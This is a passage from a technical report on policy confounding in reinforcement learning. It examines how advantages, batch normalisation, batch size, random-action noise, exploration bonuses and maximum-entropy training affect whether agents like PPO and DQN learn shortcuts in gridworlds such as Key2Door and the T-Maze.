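PPO has no long-lived buffer, but in 2025 Suau proposed that another part of the algorithm can resist policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to make rewarding actions more likely. They follow the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\; Q^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. In practice most implementations replace the Q-value with the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

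$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The usual reason for this is that it makes the gradient estimates less noisy. Suau considers what happens when the value function sees only a reduced representation $\Phi(s)$, such as the agent's location. The network then can't compute $V^\pi(s)$ for the exact state. It computes an average over all the states that look alike under $\Phi$, weighted by how often the policy visits them:

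$$V^\pi(\Phi(s)) = \sum_{s',a'} P^\pi(s',a' \mid \Phi(s))\, Q^\pi(s',a').$$

Let $p = P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ be the share of this average that belongs to the pair $(s,a)$ itself, and let $\tilde Q$ be the average Q-value of all the other pairs. Then

$$V^\pi(\Phi(s)) = p\,Q^\pi(s,a) + (1-p)\,\tilde Q,$$

and subtracting this from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives Suau's Theorem 1:

$$A^\pi_\Phi(s,a) = (1-p)\,\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \tilde Q\big).$$

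The more often a state-action pair occurs among those that look alike, the more the factor $1-p$ shrinks its update, while rare pairs keep nearly their full weight.

Suau illustrates this with Key2Door. The agent is in cell 6, next to the door, and its representation contains only its location. Moving right is correct only if the agent has the key. The first column of the table gives the probability that the policy picks the best action, and each entry in the other columns gives the Q-value followed by the advantage.

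| Probability of best action | No key, left | No key, right | Key, left | Key, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.038 / −0.657 | 0 / −0.695 | 0.662 / −0.033 | 1 / 0.305 |
| 0.6 | 0.274 / −0.608 | 0 / −0.882 | 0.839 / −0.043 | 1 / 0.118 |
| 0.7 | 0.504 / −0.456 | 0 / −0.960 | 0.905 / −0.055 | 1 / 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 0.664 / −0.321 | 0 / −0.985 | 0.934 / −0.051 | 1 / 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.759 / −0.235 | 0 / −0.994 | 0.950 / −0.044 | 1 / 0.006 |

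Moving right with the key has a Q-value of 1 in every row, but its advantage falls from 0.305 to 0.006 as the policy sharpens. Moving right without the key always has a Q-value of 0, so an agent trained on raw Q-values gets no update from that mistake. The advantage of this action falls from −0.695 to −0.994, so training on advantages strongly discourages it.

The advantage in the last column falls about fiftyfold, but the factor $1-p$ falls only sixfold, from 0.584 to about 0.10. The rest of the drop comes from the gap $Q^\pi - \tilde Q$, which shrinks from about 0.52 to 0.06. As the policy improves, the alternatives to moving right with the key become almost as good, because an agent that steps left will soon come back.

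### Why the effect depends on finite batches

Subtracting the value function doesn't change the exact gradient. The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, and the action probabilities always sum to one, so its expected contribution is

$$V^\pi(\Phi(s)) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = V^\pi(\Phi(s))\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0.$$

With infinite data, Q-values and advantages would therefore lead to the same policy. The difference arises because each update uses a small sample.

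The last row of the table can show how. Suppose the agent is in cell 6 with the key, and let $z$ be the log-odds the network assigns to moving right. Each sample changes $z$ in proportion to the action's Q-value or advantage, multiplied by 0.1 if the agent moves right and by −0.9 if it moves left.

- With Q-values, a right move contributes $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ and a left move $-0.9 \times 0.950 = -0.855$.
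- With advantages, a right move contributes $0.1 \times 0.006 = 0.0006$ and a left move $-0.9 \times (-0.044) = 0.0396$.

The Q-value and advantage updates both average 0.0045 when there are nine right moves for every left one. But a small batch may well contain no left moves. The Q-value update is then about 22 times too large, and a network whose output depends little on the key becomes more likely to move right even without the key. The same batch barely changes an agent trained on advantages.

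Suau builds on earlier work about "committal" updates, which make an agent likely to repeat whatever it has just tried. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, compared pairs of baselines (the quantity a method subtracts from the return) that produced equally noisy gradients. One baseline in a pair could still lead to committal behaviour when the other did not, so noise did not explain the difference. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, measured how fast a policy converges on an action if it samples that action forever, and showed that a value baseline makes updates less aggressive. Both papers are about agents that settle on a worse action, and Suau extends the idea to agents that ignore a variable they need.

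### Testing the advantage in the gridworlds

In 2025, Suau trained PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on either Q-values or advantages, with 10 seeds each. In all three gridworlds, the PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. REINFORCE gave similar results. When Suau flipped the signal in the T-Maze agents' input, the advantage-trained policy responded to it throughout the maze.

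That policy also kept using a variety of routes, whereas the Q-value policy settled on one path per signal. The theorem is about giving rare samples more weight, but an agent that keeps varying its route also produces more of them, which weakens the correlation in the data. The T-Maze results don't separate these two effects, but training both kinds of agent on the same stream of experience would separate them.

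The theorem also requires $Q^\pi(s,a)$ to reflect the full state, as it does when the agent computes it from the rewards that actually followed. If a network that ignores the key supplies the Q-value as well, both terms lose the same information and the theorem no longer holds in its current form. PPO normally blends observed rewards with network estimates, so it meets this condition only in part.

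The larger limitation is that the evidence for both DQN and the advantage comes from the same three purpose-built gridworlds. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks and stresses that using advantages does not guarantee a causal representation.

### Normalisation

There is an apparent contradiction between the two papers, because the PPO agents that failed in 2024 were also using advantages. Suau's hypothesis is that a standard implementation detail cancelled the benefit. Most versions of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch before an update,

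$$\tilde A_i = \frac{A_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the batch's mean and standard deviation. In Key2Door, PPO with this step performed poorly in the altered version, and PPO without it performed well.

This supports the hypothesis but doesn't fully establish what went wrong in 2024, because several settings had changed by 2025. The learning rate was four times higher, the agent in Key2Door could now see whether it had the key, and the time penalty in the T-Maze was −0.01 per step instead of −0.1.

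Suau's claim that normalisation removes the scaling effect is too strong as a general statement. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, argues that batch normalisation leaves the solution of the update problem unchanged because it applies the same two constants to every sample in a batch. Differences between those samples do keep their proportions, but the constants change from batch to batch, and in a small, lopsided batch they can badly distort the update.

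In a made-up batch of 32 samples, the size Suau used, every sample comes from cell 6 in the last row of the table. The agent moves right with the key in 31 of them and without it in one. The raw advantages add up to $31 \times 0.006 - 0.994 = -0.81$, which would push a network that uses only location away from moving right. After normalisation, the advantage is about +0.18 for each common sample and about −5.57 for the rare one. These add up to zero, so the network is no longer pushed away from moving right. A real batch would include other cells, so the cancellation would rarely be this exact.

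Normalisation also keeps updates large when they should shrink. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) argues that advantages should approach zero as a policy nears the optimum, and that dividing by a tiny $\sigma$ turns the remaining noise into a strong training signal. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) describes the same amplification when nearly all the rewards in a batch are alike. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 1,460 maths problems. Removing normalisation left the training reward about the same and improved scores on a separate competition. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, the gain was modest. Because these experiments test the model on new problems, they support the account of how normalisation distorts updates but provide little evidence about forced deviations.

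The entropy bonus may also explain why PPO does better without normalisation. Suau's agents had a bonus with a fixed coefficient of 0.01. Once the raw advantages have shrunk to a few thousandths, this bonus is relatively strong and may keep the policy somewhat random. Normalised advantages are much larger and can outweigh it. Adjusting the bonus so that policies trained with and without normalisation are equally random would show how much of the improvement comes from the advantages themselves.

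### Batch size

If small batches cause the problem, larger ones should help even when agents don't learn from advantages. Suau tested this with agents trained on Q-values. Larger batches improved their performance in the altered versions of Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason to use large batches when a method normalises advantages, because small ones give noisy estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

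The exception probably arose because the Q-value agents in the T-Maze had become almost deterministic. A larger batch is more likely to include a rare event if that event still happens, but more experience from these agents mostly repeated the same two trips. Similarly, the advantage can give a rare state-action pair a large weight only if the policy still sometimes produces that pair.

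## Do random actions break the correlation?

A simple way to keep rare experiences in the training data is to make the agent act at random some of the time, right up to the end of training.

With ε-greedy exploration, the usual choice for DQN, the agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. PPO has no equivalent setting. Its entropy bonus encourages randomness without fixing the amount, so Suau and colleagues had the environment replace a set share of the agent's actions with random ones. Sticky actions are a milder override, because the replacement is always the agent's previous action. Atari researchers also vary the start of a game, either by beginning with a random number of "do nothing" actions or by having the agent take over partway through a human's game. After that the agent is in full control, and in some games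 the idle actions make no difference. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* gives *Freeway* as an example.

### One wrong step can be enough

Random actions counter a shortcut much as old exploratory data in a replay buffer does, by supplying states where the shortcut leads to the wrong action. For example, if a random first step sends a T-Maze agent down after a green signal, and the agent then relies only on its location, it reaches the purple goal and receives −1 instead of +1.

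A little noise is enough to cause this slip. If the agent has four moves, the slip happens in one episode out of 40 with an ε of 0.1, and in one out of 20 with a 20% override. In Diversion, a single random step down puts the agent in the bottom row, and this can happen at many points along the route.

Suau and colleagues tested both forms of noise in 2024. They took the DQN setup with the small replay buffer, which had failed on the ice, and lowered ε to 0.1 instead of zero. These agents coped with the ice. For PPO, they overrode 20% of the agent's actions, and its return on the ice no longer fell after convergence. Both remedies also worked in Diversion, but neither worked in Key2Door.

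The DQN and PPO results are direct evidence about out-of-trajectory generalisation. The DQN result is cleaner because the experiment changes only the final exploration rate, whereas the override also changes the environment in which PPO trains.

### Why Key2Door is harder

A table in Suau's 2025 paper suggests why noise failed in Key2Door. For several policies, it gives the probability that an agent standing in cell 6, next to the door, does not have the key. The middle column below was calculated for this report and shows how often the environment would have to override an otherwise perfect agent to produce each policy, if the override chooses left or right with equal probability.

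| Probability of best action | Override rate needed | Chance of no key in cell 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.168 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.000 |

With two actions, half of all random overrides pick the best one, so an agent overridden 20% of the time still takes the best action 90% of the time. It therefore almost never reaches cell 6 without the key, and the training data contain almost nothing to contradict the shortcut. If the override always picked the opposite action, the agent would take the best action 80% of the time, and its chance of reaching cell 6 without the key would still be only 0.003.

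Neither paper makes this connection, which is an inference across two versions of the task. The 2024 agent started from a different cell, could not see whether it had the key, and may have had a different set of actions.

In the 2025 version, the agent starts in cell 2 and the key is to its left. To reach cell 6 without the key by the shortest route, it has to move right four times in a row when it should be moving left. If each wrong move has a probability of 0.1, this happens in one episode out of 10,000. An efficient episode takes nine steps, so 100,000 steps of training would include about one such trip. Less direct routes add a few more.

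A single random step to the right takes the agent to cell 3 without the key. An agent that relied on location there would walk on to the door and earn nothing, so training should teach the network to check for the key in cell 3. But an agent that checks will turn back at once, so it rarely sees cell 4 without the key, let alone cell 6. Random actions in Key2Door therefore probably correct the reliance on location near the usual route, but not at the far end of the corridor, where the test begins. In the T-Maze, by contrast, an agent that randomly steps onto the lower path after a green signal can keep moving right and cross over later, so one random step can yield a series of informative states.

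The unfamiliar starting history in the 2024 test may also have contributed to the failure. It can't be the only cause, because DQN passed the same test when a large buffer preserved its early, mostly random experience. According to the 2025 table, a fully random agent in cell 6 lacks the key about one time in six.

### Longer detours

The problem in Key2Door is a general one. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, point out that under ε-greedy exploration, any particular sequence of $k$ exploratory actions has probability

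$$\left(\frac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)^k,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the detour. For the four steps to cell 6 with two actions, an ε of 0.1 gives $0.05^4$, or one in 160,000.

ε-greedy exploration can in principle produce every possible trajectory, and some convergence proofs depend on this, but most of those trajectories never happen in practice. Dabney and colleagues illustrate this with an open grid in which the agent's preferred policy is to walk straight down from the top. Even with ε at 0.5, the agent was very unlikely to leave a narrow band around that path. With entirely random actions, it still needed a great many steps to reach the bottom corners.

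Their remedy, εz-greedy, is to pick a random action and repeat it for a random number of steps $n$, drawn from a distribution with a heavy tail:

$$z(n) \propto n^{-\mu}, \qquad \mu = 2.$$

Most runs are short, but long ones are far more common than under independent noise. About 17% of runs drawn from this distribution last at least four steps. In the 2025 version of Key2Door, an agent with ε at 0.1 would therefore begin an episode by walking right to cell 6 about once in 116 episodes, instead of once in 160,000. (The comparison flatters εz-greedy somewhat, because long runs mean that the agent spends more than a tenth of its time acting at random.)

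If the runs are too short, the agent keeps changing direction and doesn't get far. If very long runs are too common, it explores almost all the time and makes little use of what it has learned. In a simple chain task, where the agent has to keep moving one way to find larger rewards, distributions of run lengths between these extremes worked best.

On 57 Atari games, εz-greedy raised the median human-normalised score of R2D2, a DQN-style agent with memory, from 16.44 to 17.77. A measure of how far the agent fell short of human players dropped from 0.102 to 0.077. Most of the benefit came from games in which rewards are hard to find. These results come from ordinary play and show that longer random runs reach more of the environment, but they don't show whether the extra coverage removes shortcuts. One could test this by training the small-buffer DQN with εz-greedy in Key2Door and starting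 it next to the door.

Repeating an action only helps where the action keeps having a similar effect. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do worse than ordinary ε-greedy in a maze that changes direction every few steps, or in a grid full of mines that end the episode. An agent can also waste thousands of steps walking into a wall. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that drawing durations from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those with a lot of physical contact. Agents explored more broadly early on and reached higher final returns when the duration depended on how novel the current state was, but this too is evidence about ordinary performance.

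### What sticky actions can and cannot break

Sticky actions became common in Atari research after the 2017 review recommended them. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training such agents, turns sticky actions on by default.

Sticky actions work well for breaking a correlation with the clock, as in "Watch the Time", where one repeated action can put the agent out of step with its timer. But they can only repeat something the agent has just done. A T-Maze agent that goes up after green and then right along the upper path never chooses to go down on the way, so sticky actions can't push it onto the lower path, whereas an override that draws from all the actions can. An agent trained with sticky actions, the standard Atari noise, may therefore still have a shortcut that this noise never disrupts.

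Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this kind of noise helps neural-network agents. They trained agents to collect rewarding objects and avoid harmful ones in sets of 10 to 10,000 small mazes. In some versions, they randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward and kept the result fixed for each maze. When the chance of a flip was 50%, the agents could learn nothing that would carry over to a new maze, so a high training score had to come from memorising. The agents still reached high training scores on small sets of mazes with sticky actions at 25%, random starting positions, or both. Random starts slightly improved scores on new mazes.

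Adding the noise only after training didn't expose memorisation either. Zhang and colleagues trained agents without the noise, then added it when testing them in their training mazes. Agents that did badly on new mazes still scored well in the noisy training mazes.

The objects in a given maze have the same rewards whatever the agent does, so random actions could never break that correlation. This result therefore doesn't show that noise can't remove policy-induced shortcuts. If anything, the second result is mildly encouraging for out-of-trajectory generalisation. Agents that had memorised their mazes could still collect the rewards from random starting positions, which suggests that they hadn't tied their behaviour to one route. The second result also shows why robustness scores on familiar levels and scores on new levels can't substitute for each other.

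### The cost of noise

With enough noise, the data would include visits to cell 6 without the key. But according to the table, even a 7% chance of the agent having no key there would require overriding four out of five actions, and much less noise than that can already change which policy is best.

Suau and colleagues cite the standard illustration, a gridworld called Cliff Walking. The agent loses 1 point per step and 100 points if it steps off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge. With four actions and an ε of 0.1, each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of being a random step off the cliff, which makes the expected loss 2.5 points. Walking one row further back adds only two steps, so the longer route is better while the random actions continue.

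How random actions affect the learned policy depends on where the randomness comes from. An off-policy method such as DQN can act at random while learning the values of a policy without random actions. In Cliff Walking, Q-learning, on which DQN builds, learns the route along the cliff edge and occasionally falls off during training. An on-policy method accounts for its own random steps and learns the safer route. If the environment replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones, both kinds of method learn what is best in the noisy environment, because the noise is part of the task.

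Gradually reducing ε to zero can avoid this problem, and both methods then settle on the shortest route. But with that kind of schedule, DQN needed a large replay buffer to avoid the shortcut in the T-Maze.

The form of the noise also affects how much it hurts performance. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, a single wrong jump can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. Uniformly random actions can cause such a jump at any moment. With sticky actions, an agent can protect itself by choosing to do nothing just before it lands near the edge, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* explains. Even so, in the 2018 experiments with *Dopamine*, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and its stronger successor, Rainbow, though Rainbow still scored higher.

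On a physical system, a random action can do permanent damage. Suau and colleagues note that safety-critical applications require the agent to stay within certain limits, and they suggest randomising a simulator instead of exploring on the real system. The longer detours needed in Key2Door would increase the danger. A robot arm may recover from one random movement at the next step, but if it repeats that movement for 20 steps, it may hit an obstacle.

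## Do exploration bonuses do better than random actions?

An exploration bonus gives extra reward or priority to rare or uncertain states and actions, so unlike random actions, it takes account of what the agent has already tried. It should therefore be better at producing long detours, such as a trip to the far end of Key2Door without the key. Whether it also prevents shortcuts depends on what the bonus measures and how long it lasts.

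### The main bonuses

*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) groups bonuses by whether they measure novelty, errors in predicting the environment's dynamics, uncertainty or disagreement. The table lists common forms of these and policy entropy, which rewards varied actions rather than unfamiliar states.

| Bonus | Common form | When it is large |
|---|---|---|
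| Count | $\beta / \sqrt{N(s)}$ | The agent has rarely visited state $s$ |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | $c\sqrt{\log t / N(s,a)}$ | The agent has rarely taken action $a$ in state $s$, given its total of $t$ steps |
| Prediction error | $\lVert \hat f(s,a) - s' \rVert^2$ | A learned model $\hat f$ predicts the next state badly |
| Ensemble disagreement | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert \hat f_i(s,a) - \bar f(s,a) \rVert^2$ | $M$ separately trained models differ from their average $\bar f$ |
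| Policy entropy | $-\alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ | The policy spreads its probability over many actions |

$N$ is a count of visits, and $\beta$, $c$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the bonus. Adding a bonus to the reward makes the agent seek out unfamiliar states several steps away, but it also changes the task. UCB usually applies the bonus only when choosing actions. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of Q-value and bonus, but learns its Q-values from the original reward.

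Suppose a UCB agent in Key2Door keeps a separate count for each combination of location and key. It has rarely walked right without the key, so the bonus for doing so is large and it eventually tries. It has been in the next cell without the key even less often, so the bonus for moving right is large again and the detour tends to continue. Under ε-greedy exploration, each further step right without the key requires another unlikely random action.

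If the agent counts only locations, though, cell 6 already seems familiar, and the agent has no reason to go there without the key. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy (2022) makes the related criticism that exploration methods often rely on measures of the state and ignore the environment's causal structure.

### Bonuses that fade

Most bonuses shrink as the agent gains experience, but the agent learns the shortcut late, after it has settled on a route. In the 2024 T-Maze experiments, PPO stopped using the signal only after step 10,000, when a count bonus may already be negligible. A prediction-error bonus may disappear even sooner in a small deterministic maze, because a model can learn the dynamics quickly.

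UCB's bonus fades more slowly because the $\log t$ in its formula gradually raises the bonus of neglected actions, but the effect is small. Suppose the agent has tried an inferior action 40 times by step 10,000. By step 100,000, $\log t$ has grown by a factor of 1.25, so about 50 tries now give the same bonus. The agent therefore tries the action roughly ten more times in 90,000 steps. That may be plenty for a lookup table, which keeps what it learned from the first 40 tries, but a neural network could easily forget it between tries.

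Episodic bonuses avoid the fading by starting afresh in every episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies one called E3B, which turns the observation at step $t$ into a feature vector $\phi_t$ and pays

$$b_t = \phi_t^\top M_t^{-1}\,\phi_t, \qquad M_t = \lambda I + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \phi_k \phi_k^\top,$$

where the sum covers only the current episode. If the features simply mark which cell the agent is in, the bonus is $1/(n+\lambda)$ after $n$ earlier visits to that cell. In the T-Maze, such a bonus would reward the agent for visiting both paths in the same episode, even late in training. Trips along the upper path after a purple signal would then keep appearing in the data.

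The drawback of an exploration bonus is that the agent may learn to wander. A "potential-based" bonus, which is the difference between scores assigned to successive states, leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the scores cancel over an episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* notes that E3B's bonus is not potential-based and may alter the optimal policy. The same is true of NovelD, which rewards the agent for moving to a state more novel than the last, but only on the first visit to that state in an episode. Broader exploration can also increase an agent's value error.

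### A small grid with a new starting point

The best-known evidence that directed exploration helps agents generalise comes from *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023). Its simplest experiment uses a 5 × 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach an adjacent corner, four steps away. It receives +2 at the goal and −0.04 on every other step. At test time, it starts from a different corner, eight steps from the goal.

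Jiang and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning with either ε-greedy exploration or UCB. They tried ten settings of each, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per setting, and reported each method's best setting by average test return. Both methods quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, UCB reliably found the best route, while ε-greedy did far worse and varied widely between runs, even with its best ε of 0.9, the highest value they tried.

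An agent acting at random nine times out of ten could still fail to learn a grid of 25 cells. It probably visited the distant cells but learned little on each visit, because the learning rate was 0.05 divided by the square root of the number of steps and had fallen to 0.0005 by step 10,000. UCB spreads its visits more evenly, so distant cells receive more updates while the learning rate is still high. Jiang and colleagues connect this to a theoretical result for Q-learning, in which the number of steps needed to learn every value accurately is inversely proportional to how often the agent visits the least-visited state-action pair.

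The learning algorithm also mattered. Sarsa(λ), which uses ε-greedy exploration but updates values along the whole trajectory after each reward, scored between ε-greedy and UCB, as did a policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus. The results were similar in a second experiment on a 7 × 7 grid, where the start stayed the same but a gust of wind at test time had a 40% chance of blowing the agent two cells off course. Like the ice in the T-Maze, the wind pushes the agent into cells that it could have reached in training.

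However, all these agents stored their values in a lookup table, which can't learn to ignore a variable. On the training route in the 5 × 5 grid, the agent's row never changes, so a neural network could learn to ignore it, as PPO did in Diversion. The ε-greedy agents failed because their values for rarely visited cells were poor, and UCB corrected those values. The experiment is good evidence about coverage, but it can't show that UCB prevents a shortcut.

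Jiang and colleagues address shortcuts more directly in a thought experiment based on the game *Bigfish*, in which the player eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. In the training level, swimming up is the quickest way to reach a small fish and also avoids a big one. An agent that always swims up cannot tell "move up" from "avoid the big fish". If the big fish is above the agent in a test level, following "move up" gets the agent eaten. An agent that has explored enough to meet big fish from several directions has the data to tell the two rules apart.

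### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Jiang and colleagues developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE) for larger games, where almost every screen is new and visit counts are of little use. EDE estimates uncertainty instead, and separates epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which more data can't reduce. This distinction matters when an agent trains on many levels at once, because two levels can show the same screen but lead to different returns, and revisiting that screen won't make the return predictable.

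EDE builds on QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns as $N = 200$ quantiles instead of a single average. It has $M = 5$ output heads, each with its own random initialisation and training batches. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the $j$th quantile from head $i$, $\bar\theta_j$ the average over heads and $Q$ the overall average, then

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij} - \bar\theta_j\big)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\bar\theta_j - Q\big)^2.$$

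For example, suppose there are two heads with two quantiles each. If both heads predict returns of 0 and 10, all the variance is within the heads, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 25. If one head predicts 0 and 0 while the other predicts 10 and 10, all the variance is between the heads, so the epistemic part is 25 and the aleatoric part is 0. EDE chooses the action with the highest $Q + \varphi\,\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}$, so an action gets an exploration bonus only in the second case.

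Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that even with UCB, a network that has learned a good policy may forget what it learned about rarely seen states. To counter this, they collect data with 64 parallel copies of the agent, each with a different exploration coefficient, so that some keep exploring more than others. The coefficients range from about 18 down to 0.5 with their settings.

EDE was tested on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, after training for 25 million steps on 200 levels per game. Its median normalised score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, and its interquartile mean was more than twice as high. The results were uneven, as the table shows. IDAAC, then the leading method built on PPO, had been tuned for each game, while EDE was tuned only on *Bigfish*.

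| Test score | PPO | IDAAC | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 3.7 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 37.0 | 49.6 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

EDE and other value-based methods did much worse than PPO-style methods on four games: *Maze*, *Miner*, *Chaser* and *Heist*. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these games require long-range planning. On Crafter, a survival game with a new world in every episode, they replaced only the exploration method in Rainbow, and the score rose from 4.3% to 11.7%, compared with 12.1% for a larger specialised network.

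The ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time, support the design:

- Using epistemic uncertainty without the varied coefficients improved on QR-DQN but fell short of the full method, and the varied coefficients alone did worse still.
- Exploring with total uncertainty did significantly worse than using the epistemic part alone. An ordinary DQN ensemble, which cannot separate the two, did worse than plain DQN.
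- εz-greedy, which repeats a random action for several steps, improved only marginally on QR-DQN. Jiang and colleagues suggest that long detours are wasteful when the agent already knows the states they lead to.

This is fairly strong evidence that a well-aimed bonus beats random actions in ordinary training and on new levels. It doesn't isolate the effect on generalisation, because EDE often learned the training levels better too. On *Bigfish*, it scored 27.5 in training against PPO's 9.2. Also, no one forced the agents off their usual routes through familiar levels.

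EDE might also fail to detect a shortcut once it had formed, because its five heads share one feature extractor, the part of the network that turns the screen into features. In a T-Maze, if the extractor dropped the signal, all five heads would give the green goal a high value even after a purple signal, so they would disagree little where the agent was wrong.

### Maximum-entropy training

Maximum-entropy methods such as SAC reward the policy for staying random throughout training, so their bonus need not fade. They maximise

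$$J(\pi; p, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t \mid s_t]\right],$$

where $p$ is the environment's dynamics and $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ the entropy of the policy's action choice. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this gives some protection against changes in the dynamics. With $\alpha = 1$, their main theorem states that

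$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal{P}}} J(\pi; \tilde p, r) \;\geq\; \exp\big(J(\pi; p, \bar r) + \log T\big).$$

The left side is the worst result over a set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}$ of altered dynamics, and training to raise the right side raises a lower bound on that result. The set includes dynamics in which a few transitions change a lot or many change a little, up to a limit on the total change. This limit is at least as large as the policy's entropy, so a more random policy is protected against a wider range of changes.

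The theorem has several conditions. The reward has to be positive, and the agent must train on a different, pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}[s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t],$$

which can be hard to compute because it depends on how random the environment is. An agent trained on $r$ itself has no such guarantee for $r$. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that robustness requires a relatively large entropy coefficient.

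The guarantee would not cover the ice in the T-Maze. The theorem measures a change in dynamics by the ratio $p(s' \mid s,a)/\tilde p(s' \mid s,a)$. If the agent always slips on the ice, the transition it would normally make has a probability of 1 in the original maze and 0 on the ice, so the ratio is infinite and exceeds any budget. More generally, the theorem concerns returns under nearby dynamics and gives no guarantee about which variables a network keeps.

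The experiments are more encouraging. In one, Eysenbach and Levine trained agents to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot arm, then moved the puck after 20 steps of the episode, which is close to an out-of-trajectory test. All the agents did well without the disturbance, but only those trained with the largest entropy coefficient coped with larger shifts. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst small displacement of the hole. Only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded at 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither type of agent succeeded beyond that. The maximum-entropy policy took many routes to the hole, while the standard policy always took the same one. Wider coverage could explain these results whether or not the standard agents had learned a shortcut.

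In a further experiment, a maximum-entropy policy had an advantage over a standard policy with added noise. The agent had to pass some penalised areas early in a two-dimensional navigation task and then cross open space. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic beside the penalised areas and more random afterwards, which often let it get around a new obstacle. Adding independent noise to a standard policy could also get the agent past the obstacle, but only by making it enter the penalised areas. An entropy bonus can therefore reduce the Cliff Walking problem, because the agent learns where random actions lose little reward.

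### Why PPO's entropy bonus was not enough

Suau and colleagues found that PPO failed in the 2024 gridworlds when forced off its route, even though it had an entropy bonus. The bonus may have been too small relative to the reward lost by taking a detour. With fixed Q-values, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. If taking the wrong path first adds two steps for a T-Maze agent, the 2024 penalty of 0.1 per step reduces its return by 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the coefficient Suau used in 2025, the odds of taking the detour instead of the direct route are $e^{-20}$, or about one in 500 million, ignoring discounting and advantage normalisation.

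The 2025 penalty of 0.01 per step gives a much higher probability, $e^{-2}$, or about one in seven. But the agents Suau trained on raw Q-values still settled on one path per signal, apparently because the noisy updates described earlier overwhelmed the bonus.

SAC's stronger emphasis on entropy doesn't guarantee a sound representation either. In a small simulated task from *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward depended on one state variable, $X$, but the training data wrongly suggested that a second variable, $Z$, also affected it. SAC learned to rely on $Z$ and did worse when the environment was changed. A version that also learned a model of the reward from the same data failed completely in the most extreme test. Both results come from an altered environment, so they show only that entropy doesn't always remove spurious correlations.

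### Exploring at test time

The methods so far explore only during training and rely on the finished policy to handle new situations. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) introduced ExpGen, which also explores at test time. It trains an ensemble of agents to maximise reward and a separate policy solely to visit as many different states as possible. At test time, the agent takes the ensemble's action if its members agree; otherwise, the exploration policy takes over until the agent reaches a state where they may agree again.

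The exploration policy maximises the entropy of the states visited within an episode, rather than the entropy of its actions. It receives the reward

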